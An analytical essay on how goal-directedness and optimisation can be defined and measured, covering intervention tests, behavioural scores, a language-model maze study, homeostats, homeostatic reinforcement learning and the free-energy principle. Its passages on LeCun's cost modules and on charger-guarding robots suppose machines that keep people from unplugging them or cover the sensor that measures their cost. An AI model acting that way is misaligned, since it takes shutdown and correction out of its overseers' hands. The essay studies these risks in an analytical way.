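On other definitions, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. One of Filan's two counterexamples in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* is a bottle cap. Without the cap, the bottle would lose water through spills and evaporation, so the cap would count as optimising the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

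A defender could reply that "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "an optimiser of water". That reply doesn't work for Filan's second example, his own liver, because a liver is hard to describe simply. Without his liver he would earn nothing, and hardly any change to how it works would make him richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

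Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. On the liver, Flint replies that the earner and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This reply is reasonable for the liver but less helpful for AI. Someone who asks whether a language model has a goal is asking about one part of a system, since the model always runs inside a harness and usually works for a person.

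Readers of Filan's post suggested other ways to repair the definition. One proposed that an optimiser must sense something, have at least two possible actions, and link what it senses to what it does in a way that tends to raise the quantity being optimised. The cap senses nothing, and the liver senses blood but not bank balances. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that had its own manufacturing arms and that nobody could get off the bottle. This reader thought the real difference was that an ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances, which is also how Flint distinguishes his ball from his robot. A third suggested that the cap and the liver are at least "downstream" of real optimisers, the cap of a designer and the liver of evolution. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns.

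Filan later noticed that the with-and-without comparison also misses real optimisers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use to study moral responsibility. Suppose a gardener keeps a lawn green while a neighbour stands ready to water it if the gardener stops. The lawn would be just as green without the gardener, but the gardener is still trying to keep it green.

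### Whether the system would have acted differently

One way to tell whether the gardener has a goal is to ask what the gardener would have done if watering turned grass brown. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this question into a formal test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

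The paper's running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the ice will start choosing left.

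The same method can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues use this comparison in a procedure that identifies, from a set of such experiments, which variables are decisions and which are the outcomes those decisions aim for.

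The result of reversing the effect of what a system does depends on when the reversal happens, because a system can only take account of a change it can learn about. For a ball in a bowl, the reversal means turning the bowl upside down. For a thermostat, it means replacing the heater with a cooler. For a program trained by trial and error to steer a cart to a marked spot, it means making "left" steer right and "right" steer left.

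| System | Reversed before design or training | Reversed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | The ball rolls off the upturned bowl | The ball rolls off the upturned bowl |
| Thermostat | The designer wires it the other way, and the room stays at its setting | The room moves further and further from its setting |
| Trained navigator | Training produces the opposite commands, and the cart arrives | The cart steers away from the spot |

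The ball's behaviour doesn't depend on where rolling will take it, so it doesn't adapt in either case. The thermostat doesn't adapt by itself, but the thermostat and its designer together do. The navigator is similar once its parameters are frozen. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the finished policy generally isn't. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

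A finished chess program that can beat anyone has a goal in the ordinary sense, as the Go program does, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. The test changes the rules, and the program pursues its goal only under the rules it trained on. People pass the test without a designer retraining them. If someone secretly reversed a driver's steering, the driver would swerve the wrong way at first, then notice and adapt.

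A language model could also pass this test. Its weights are frozen, but the text it reads might include a warning that the commands are reversed, or a record of several moves that went the wrong way. A capable model may well change its commands as a result, and the adaptation would then belong to the running model and not just to its training.

The test works only if someone can make the change and the system can find out about it. The proof that the procedure identifies exactly the right agents also assumes that every agent acts optimally, which real systems don't.

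### Putting a number on goal-directedness

A yes-or-no test is of little use for systems that pursue a goal badly or only some of the time. Two proposed scores for goal-directedness start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description lists what the system does in each situation. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts well for that goal. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

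P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here D is the weighted average of the observed actions' probability over the possible devices, and G is the weighted average over the possible goals. In the most general version, a device description ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight.

We could describe a falling stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground, but that wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola, as Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the setting". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a reactive mechanism, but describing it as one takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

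Orseau and colleagues apply the formula to a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its previous move and whatever is directly ahead, while an agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. If the triangle takes ten steps straight toward the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it and each step the only best move, their formulas give G ≈ 1/44 and D = 1/286, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.87. Yet a device that always goes straight would leave the same track. The agent explanation scores higher mainly because the average over devices is spread across many more possible behaviours. The score therefore depends partly on which devices and goals someone chose to include. Kenton and colleagues add that the score is based only on what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to fit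 a pipe could be classified as an agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They express the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They don't assume that the system is good at achieving it. For a single decision, they predict each action a with probability

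p(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β stands for competence. When β is 0 the prediction is a random choice, and when β is very large it is nearly perfect play. With n available actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[log p(a) − log(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the system actually does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. When there are several decisions, the score adds up the terms for each.

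Suppose a mouse has to choose between left and right, can see where the cheese is, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best value of β predicts that 80%, and the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives log ½, or about −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score measures how strongly the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour, whether the mouse runs toward it or away from it.

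A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. It also scores lower for goals that are easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a small grid world, the score for reaching it fell even though the system was still acting optimally, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

If a system can affect the state of the world next week only through its state tomorrow, the system must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Someone watching it might then mistake a step toward the final goal for the goal itself.

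The main weakness is that someone has to choose which outcomes to measure. A system directed at something nobody thought to measure can get a misleadingly low score. The score can also be misleadingly high, because a system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum when scored on its own actions, if the researcher allows enough utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative.

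### Measurements on language models

A grid world avoids that problem because researchers can score where the model ends up. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, by giving it a text map of a maze and asking it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones across five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid.

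The model made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed the maze, or swapped the start and the goal. A model that simply tended to move right, for example, would have done much worse on some of these versions. The changes rearranged the map but not what each command did, so they are closer to Flint's disturbances than to reversing the steering.

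The researchers also tested the model in mazes with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A model with no tendency to seek keys would presumably have done so in about half. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), but that difference could easily be chance.

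The preference for keys is better evidence, and it suggests that the goal square doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. Keys are usually worth having in stories and games, so the model may have learned to go for them whether or not they are useful.

A wrong move can also come from a lack of skill. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks used to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, showing approximately where the model and the goal were, as well as some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so some of its mistakes may have been sensible given an inaccurate map.

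In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) address the same problem by comparing a model's behaviour with the best it could do given its measured abilities. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's group found that goal-directedness is distinct from performance and carries over from one task to another.

The maze experiment is fairly good evidence that a language model can pursue a goal in the ordinary sense. But the goal came from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model would pursue anything if nobody gave it a task.

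### Why everything maximises something

Any score of this kind needs limits on which utility functions count, because without them every system is a perfect maximiser. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows this with a simple construction. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. For any system at all, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

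Any system can be described as maximising a utility function U, if we define U to give 1 at every step for what the system actually does and less for any other behaviour. Even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises the U that rewards its twitches. Saying that a system maximises something therefore doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, because we would have to know its behaviour already to write down this U.

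Shah criticises a popular argument about advanced AI. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something they like better. A trader can repeat the same three swaps with them indefinitely, collecting three pennies each time. Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. The best-known theorem behind them, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Proponents of the argument claim that a superintelligent system would not leave itself open to exploitation, so it would look like such a maximiser and would therefore pursue goals in dangerous ways.

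Shah accepts that the system would look like a maximiser but denies that it must therefore have goals. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, because there is nothing it will pay for. The theorem assumes preferences and shows how to act on them consistently, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system has any. He makes a similar point about Omohundro's argument for basic drives, which defines an AI from the start as something with goals.

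Shah notes that a twitching robot, though it doesn't look intelligent, could contain an excellent model of the world that never affects how it moves. This example counts against the standing-drive view, at least if understanding the world is enough for intelligence. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but he thinks that is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from what intelligence is. The example leaves open whether a *useful* intelligence could do without goals, since the robot never uses its knowledge.

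Coherence could still matter once a system has some preferences about the world and can revise itself. It then has a reason to remove conflicts among those preferences, because the conflicts keep it from getting some of what it prefers. This could make a vaguely goal-directed system more goal-directed. Shah also expects that a system built to maximise an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

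Limiting the utility function makes the claim meaningful again. MacDermott and colleagues suggest defining utility over outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. If utility depends only on the temperature of the room, a thermostat can score well, while a twitching robot scores zero. Another option is to penalise complicated utility functions. For a robot that follows a long list of random movements, Shah's U is at least as long as the list, so calling the robot a maximiser doesn't shorten the description of its behaviour.

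### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because someone has to choose these limits. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

Their most persuasive point is that behavior may not reveal exactly what a system's goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. Its path through one maze could fit all of these. They also point out that a system need not fully represent its goal internally. A mouse may be searching for something yellow without knowing that it is searching for cheese. Real systems also act among other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, what each should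 do depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's technical objections are weaker. They argue that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so any mouse would count as directed toward cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero in that case. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that zero is also the highest score available there. A maximum of zero seems fine, since no behaviour in such a maze could be evidence of wanting cheese.

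They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from the weights alone which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network. But very different sets of weights can do the same job, so goals are hard to find in raw weights. Arghal and colleagues looked at the activity of a running model instead and found the approximate location of its goal.

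Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the reply that these measures are useful in practice even if goals are elusive in theory. A stronger reply is that a measurement can depend on a choice of description and still be objective. The speed of a train depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen the track, the speed is a matter of fact. Likewise, once we have settled which outcomes to record and what to change, whether the mouse switches from right to left is a matter of fact. We can also narrow down the description of a goal with more experiments, such as replacing the cheese with bread.

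Filan disagrees with the observer-based view more directly. A reader of his post argued that nothing is an optimiser except in the mind of someone who doesn't understand it, and compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pan of boiling water, which also seem to be born, grow, split and die. Filan answered that even if he understood a simple optimisation algorithm down to the physics, it would still seem to him to be optimising. He regards agency as a fact about a system's mechanics, though he later wrote in a review of his post that he knew of no definition that captures it.

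The objection has more force against a finding that a system has *no* goal, because it covers only the outcomes someone thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean the system lacks it.

### A system that only answers questions

The observer view depends on systems that take a question, write an answer and stop. Flint counts a network that recognises faces in a single pass as an AI system but not an optimizing system, and a model that answers in one word is much the same. A model that reasons at length before answering is more like the program that finds √2. If someone corrupts a line of its working and the model corrects it, the text tends toward a correct answer from many starting points. But this tendency is limited to the text. If the reader then misunderstands or ignores the answer, the model does nothing.

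Such a system would probably fall near the thermostat in Orseau and colleagues' comparison, since "it gives correct answers" and "it wants to give correct answers" are about equally simple descriptions. MacDermott and colleagues' score would be informative only when applied to something outside the text, such as what the reader does next.

The intervention test gives a clearer result. Suppose someone asks the system how many people live in a town. In one version, a high answer wins the system's developer a large contract, and in the other it loses the contract. The population is the same in both, so the evidence gives no reason to answer differently. If the answer is higher in the first version than in the second, the system is responding to the expected effects of its answer.

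Whether the system responds probably depends on how the developer trained it. If it was trained only to match fixed records that did not depend on its answers, training gave it no reason to favour the contract (a property called consequence invariance). If it was trained on readers' ratings, reversing what readers reward before training would change its answers. The training process would then count as an agent that pursues ratings, although the finished system only answers questions.

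A researcher could also run the test on a finished model by describing the contract in the prompt. An unchanged answer would be evidence that the model has no preference about the contract, but it could still have preferences about other effects of its answers.

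## Built-in drives in organisms and machines

A question-answering system may or may not acquire preferences from its training. Animals have some built in, such as those behind hunger and thirst. Since the 1940s, engineers have built machines with similar drives, a few of them simple enough to trace wire by wire. These simple machines have a drive but hardly any intelligence. The standing-drive view claims that intelligence requires a drive, so the machines support it only if every intelligence must share whatever drives them.

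### A machine that settles

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed his homeostat in 1948. It consists of four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Ashby explains in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that the machine's four main variables are the angles by which the magnets deviate from their central positions. Each unit puts out a current in proportion to its magnet's angle, and the current pushes on the magnets of the other three. Every connection has one setting for the direction of the push and another for its strength.

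Under some settings, the pushes counteract any disturbance, so a magnet that someone moves aside soon returns to the centre. Under others, the pushes reinforce one another, and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

The homeostat can change these settings itself. When a magnet passes about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a rotary switch steps to its next position. Each position holds a different group of settings, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back within the limit. With four switches of 25 positions each, the machine has 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations.

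In one demonstration, an operator reversed a connection in a single unit that fed its output back into itself. The unit's magnet became unstable, and the first new setting the machine tried happened to stabilise it. After a second reversal, three settings failed before the fourth worked. Ashby also tried complications that he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. When an operator joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, the machine became unstable, then found settings that restored its stability. It became unstable again when the operator removed the fibre, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

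Ashby compares the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons, the flaps that roll the plane, are reversed. The autopilot would respond to a small roll by increasing it, and would keep doing so to the end. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll passed the limit, it would try other settings until one levelled the plane. It can therefore adapt to a reversal made after it is built, which a thermostat can't do. But it adapts by trial and error, and a plane in flight allows little time for errors. In *Andy Pickering*, an interview from The Santiago Boys, the historian Andrew Pickering points out that the homeostat was not trying to understand the world.

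Ashby thought that animals learn in much the same way. An animal has what he calls essential variables, which must stay within certain limits for it to live. When one of them strays too far, the animal's behaviour changes, and this has to happen before the variable reaches a fatal value. His first example is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the biologist Herbert Jennings exposed to a stream of carmine grains. It bent aside, then reversed the current of water at its mouth, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Ashby has to assume that *Stentor* contains something like the homeostat's switches.

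The homeostat also helps clarify what it means to act unprompted. According to Time's *The Thinking Machine* (1949), Ashby said that calculating machines merely take orders, while his acts on its own. His book helps explain that claim. Someone who watches only the magnets will see the machine change its behaviour for no visible reason and may well call the change spontaneous, but could predict it by watching the switches too.

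Once stable, the homeostat does nothing until something disturbs it. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter compared it to a cat or dog asleep by the fire, which stirs only when disturbed and then settles down again.

### A machine that keeps moving

Walter had built the first two of his own robots, Elmer and Elsie, by the end of 1949. People called them tortoises because of their domed shells. Each had a photocell, two vacuum tubes, a motor to drive the front wheel and another to steer it. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reprints Walter's notes on how they worked.

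In the dark, the driving motor runs at half speed while the steering motor keeps turning the wheel, so the tortoise travels in loops and the photocell sweeps the room. A moderate light stops the steering motor and puts the driving motor at full speed, and the tortoise heads roughly towards the light. If it drifts off course and the photocell loses the light, the steering motor starts again and runs until the photocell finds the light, which leaves the tortoise better aimed. Close to a bright lamp, the steering motor comes back on and the tortoise veers away, so in Walter's words it "seeks an optimum light, not a maximum".

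The robot's looping "continues indefinitely in the dark". Walter regarded this as exploration, and contrasted his robot with a typewriter or a computer, which does nothing until someone operates it. He also gave Elsie a hutch with a battery charger, to which she was supposed to return when her power ran low. A newsreel shows her heading straight for the hutch, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled her steering for the shot.

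The tortoise's roaming is weaker support for the standing-drive view than it seems, because it depends on a design choice. The tortoise roams when switched on because Walter chose to have the driving motor run in the absence of light. If he had made the motor run only when the photocell detected a light, a very similar robot would have sat still in the dark.

The tortoise does use an instability, but its role is to free the tortoise from obstacles. When the shell touches an obstacle, a switch connects the amplifier's output back to its input, and the circuit oscillates about once a second, much as a microphone howls in front of its own loudspeaker. The oscillation makes the tortoise butt, turn and recoil until it is clear, and then the photocell again determines where it goes. Walter noted that the positive feedback helps the tortoise reach a light when the way is cluttered.

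The two machines also differ less than Walter's joke about the sleeping pet suggests. Ashby speculated about a homeostat on wheels whose limits were set so that it would seek bright places, and Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, reports that simulations of such a robot work. Whether a machine with this sort of drive ever rests depends partly on its surroundings. The robot can settle beside a lamp that stays still, but it has to keep adjusting if the lamp keeps moving.

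### Hunger as a distance

A homeostat keeps its settings when its magnet is at 44 degrees but changes them at random at 46. Hunger grows more gradually, and a hungry animal learns which actions relieve it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes this by combining a set point with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward.

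Let h_i be the present level of some quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, and let h_i* be its set point. The drive is

D = (Σ |h_i* − h_i|^n)^(1/m)

where the sum runs over all the regulated quantities. With n and m both equal to 2, this is the straight-line distance between the animal's present state and its ideal one. Keramati and Gutkin usually make n larger than m, and m larger than 1, so that the drive grows faster than the shortfall does. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

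r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal is 4 units short of energy but has all the water it needs. Its drive is the square root of 4⁴, which is 16. A snack worth one unit of energy leaves it 3 units short, with a drive of 9, so the reward is 7. For an animal only 1 unit short, the same snack lowers the drive from 1 to 0, so the reward is 1. For one that has already eaten enough, the snack raises the drive from 0 to 1, which makes it a punishment. Food is also less rewarding to a hungry animal if it is thirsty. If the first animal is also 3 units short of water, the snack lowers its drive from about 18.4 to 12.7, a reward of 5.6 instead of 7.

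Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as possible, provided it discounts the future. Let each step into the future multiply a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. Adding up all the future rewards and rearranging gives

Σ γ^t r_t = D_0 − (1 − γ) Σ γ^t D_(t+1)

The animal can't change D_0, the drive it starts with, so it can increase its total reward only by lowering the drive in the steps that follow. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that starved for a month and then ate its fill would earn the same total reward as one that ate at once.

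This drive can also make an animal act before anything has gone wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the formula above learned the same response, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point. The homeostat's switches, by contrast, act only after a limit has been crossed.

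The formula does not produce constant activity by itself. An animal at all its set points has a drive of zero and nothing to gain from acting now, though it may act to prevent a shortfall that it foresees. Animals keep acting because their bodies use up energy and lose water, so they rarely stay at their set points for long. A language model's weights do not run down between conversations. A designer could give an AI system this kind of reward, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to artificial agents. But if none of the system's regulated quantities left its set point, every action would earn zero reward.

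An animal can also pursue things that don't serve the drive's purpose. A meal takes time to digest, so the animal has to estimate the meal's benefit, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it uses taste and similar cues to do so. Very tasty food may then seem more useful than it is, which could help explain overeating.

### Acting to stay in existence

On one influential view, all of these formulas and circuits leave out what makes a goal an organism's own. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that a living thing has a stake in its surroundings because it must continually exchange matter with them to exist. A stone has no such stake, and neither does a homeostat, whose magnets could stay at their limits indefinitely without harming the machine.

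The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added that staying in existence is not enough for a system to have goals of its own, since it could last by luck until it fell apart. It must also detect that it is moving toward the limit of what it can survive and do something about it. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this idea into a definition with three conditions. On their account, an agent must produce and maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by a norm that comes from its own need to continue.

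A bacterium that swims toward sugar is the standard example of a built-in drive. The robot Elsie is a harder case, since it has to recharge to keep moving. But it does not build or repair itself, and with a flat battery it would stay intact until someone charged it.

This account explains why a living thing's drive never ends. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* (2019) states that the organism's goal "consists in sustaining the continuous process itself". Eating does not complete this goal the way checkmate completes a game of chess. But the account does little to support the standing-drive view of AI. If only a system that must act to keep existing has goals of its own, then a program on a server has none, however intelligent it is, because its existence depends on maintenance by people.

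Critics can fairly object that tying goals to instability settles how to use the word "goal" but not how a system will behave. For example, two robots might both keep people away from a charger, one because it would fall apart without a charge and the other because it has instructions to guard the charger, though it runs on a permanent supply. Jonas's followers might say that only the first has a goal of its own, but both robots would get in the way of anyone who needed to unplug the charger.

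A defender could answer that the two robots would behave differently if the charger broke. The first would have to look for another source of power, while the second might go on guarding a useless box. That difference would be real and useful to know about, but an engineer could remove it by instructing the second robot to look for a new charger whenever the old one broke. The second robot would still have nothing at stake. Shkolnikov, whose 2026 experiment appears below, notes that researchers still disagree even about whether to call simple organisms agents.

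### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle makes a broader claim than Jonas did, and one that looks more favourable to a universal drive. It holds that living systems resist disorder by acting to minimise surprise. *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (2012) defines surprise as the improbability of what the senses register, under the brain's model of the world. In symbols, the surprise of an observation o under a model m is

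−ln p(o | m)

An observation's surprise rises as its probability falls, from about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 to about 4.6 at 0.01. Free energy, a related quantity, is never smaller than the surprise and is easier for a brain to compute. A creature can lower free energy by improving its model, or by acting so that it encounters what the model predicts. If all perception involves this process, one might conclude that every intelligence has a drive to minimise surprise.

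But a creature that wanted to avoid surprises could go into a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), an early statement of the theory, acknowledges that sampling the world to confirm expectations may seem to leave no place for exploration, and suggests that a creature might search at random for unsurprising observations. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently restated the objection. He argues that staying in the dark would indeed avoid surprises, and that because animals don't do it, perception and action must have other purposes.

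Friston and his colleagues reply that the objection confuses two meanings of surprise. A dark room is easy to predict, but surprise in their sense depends on the creature's model, and most creatures' models predict that they will be warm, fed and active. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives an aversion to dehydration as an example of a prior belief that a creature might inherit. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) answers Godfrey-Smith in the same way, and adds that models differ between species and individuals, so a bat might find the dark room normal.

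Suppose a creature's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being somewhere light with food, and 0.1 to being in the dark without any. Its surprise is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, in the dark and −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, in the light, so it has a reason to leave the dark room.

However, the creature now has a reason to stay in a bright room for good, instead of a dark one. If it spent a tenth of its time in the dark, as its model predicts, its average surprise would be 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.3, or about 0.33, three times what it would be if it never left the light. Defenders can fix this with a richer model, such as one in which staying in one place for a long time makes hunger more likely. They can also have the creature minimise the free energy it expects in future, which favours informative observations and so builds in something like curiosity. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment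 systems* (2018) recommends the second solution.

Another reply is that creatures leave the room out of optimism, because they believe there will be something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that a creature that sat in the dark because it expected to be there would be "optimistic" in the same sense.

The reply based on the creature's model solves the dark-room problem, but it requires at least some of the creature's expectations to resist evidence. If experience could freely revise its expectation of light and food, the creature would learn to expect the dark and would stop trying to leave. Expectations that resist evidence in this way behave more like wants than ordinary beliefs. Someone who has spent a year in a dark cell knows that tomorrow will be dark too, and still wants to get out. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their drive can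 be read as surprise. If a creature's model gives its temperature a bell-shaped distribution around 37 degrees, then the surprise, −ln p, rises with the square of the distance from 37, so the expectation is a set point.

The free-energy principle doesn't show that every intelligence has a drive of the kind that matters in this dispute. Where theorists put preferences into the model, minimising free energy leads a creature to pursue them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also considers what happens when they leave preferences out, as they might when modelling someone in a laboratory who only has to report which way some dots are moving. Minimising free energy then only produces the best fit between the model and the world, which is all the observer view requires of an intelligent system.

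### Drives that designers write in

If a theorist can include or omit preferences, so can a designer. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design with explicit drives in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One module predicts the result of each possible action. Another, the cost module, rates how bad each predicted result would be, and the system chooses the actions with the lowest total cost.

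The cost module has two parts. The first, the "intrinsic cost", measures the system's immediate discomfort, roughly as pain and hunger do for an animal. The designer fixes it in advance, and training can't alter it. A robot might have a low intrinsic cost when it is standing up, its battery is full, people near it are happy, or it meets something new. The second part, a trainable critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

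LeCun expects this arrangement to keep machines under control. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. They argued that evolution produced this wish in people, and that an AI would have it only if someone put it there. LeCun has since promoted designs like his 2022 proposal under the name "objective-driven AI". These systems can act only by satisfying objectives and safety limits that people have built in. At the end of 2025, he left Meta to start a company that develops world models, the part of the design that predicts the results of actions.

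He combines a version of the observer view about intelligence with a recommendation to add drives anyway. Adding drives has its own risks. A robot with a cost function that penalizes a low battery has a reason to keep people from unplugging it, even if its designers never thought of that. Hard-coding the cost doesn't fully determine the behaviour, because the critic and the predictions still come from training. A system may also find an unexpected way to keep the cost low, such as covering the sensor that measures it.

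### A drive from survival alone

A designer could instead let the drive develop by itself. *Artificial Id*, a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov, explores this possibility. It borrows Freud's terms for an AI system with two parts. The "ego" would be a language model that works out how to do things, while an "artificial id" would determine whether the system continues, stops or changes what it is doing. Shkolnikov wants the id to take over some of the decisions a harness now makes. His experiment covers only a tiny version of the id.

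The simulation takes place in a virtual Petri dish, where a simulated body moves among sources that its sensors can detect, one of which is food. A weak built-in force pulls the body toward a rough estimate of the food's location, and a controller adds a second force. In the worlds where sensing matters, the controller has 20 parameters, far too few for general reasoning.

Each controller has an internal clock and expires when the clock runs out. Near food, the clock runs twenty times slower. When a controller expires, a slightly mutated copy of a randomly chosen survivor takes over its body, with the body's position and speed unchanged. No controller receives a reward or can detect how long it has left. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 such lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes and repeated each condition with three random seeds. His main measure is the share of time spent close enough to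 the food to slow the clock, averaged over the last twenty lifetimes.

In World 1 the controllers evolved to push backward almost constantly, although the estimate of the food's position is fairly good there and Shkolnikov expected them to learn to steer by their sensors. The push keeps the body too slow for its heading to update, and together with the built-in pull it leaves the body resting just inside the feeding zone. A controller that senses nothing and applies the same constant push does equally well. Steering by the sensors would have worked better, since a controller that Shkolnikov designed by hand beat the evolved ones, but the constant push was easier to evolve.

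He then tested the controllers in World 2, where the trick is not enough because the food moves while the estimate of its position stays out of date. The first, unselected controllers spent 3.4% of their time near the food. After selection, the figure was 68.4%, 74.0% and 85.6% in the three runs, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push and 67.4% for Shkolnikov's hand-built controller. The evolved controllers relied on the input that gives the direction of the food, since their performance fell sharply when he removed it.

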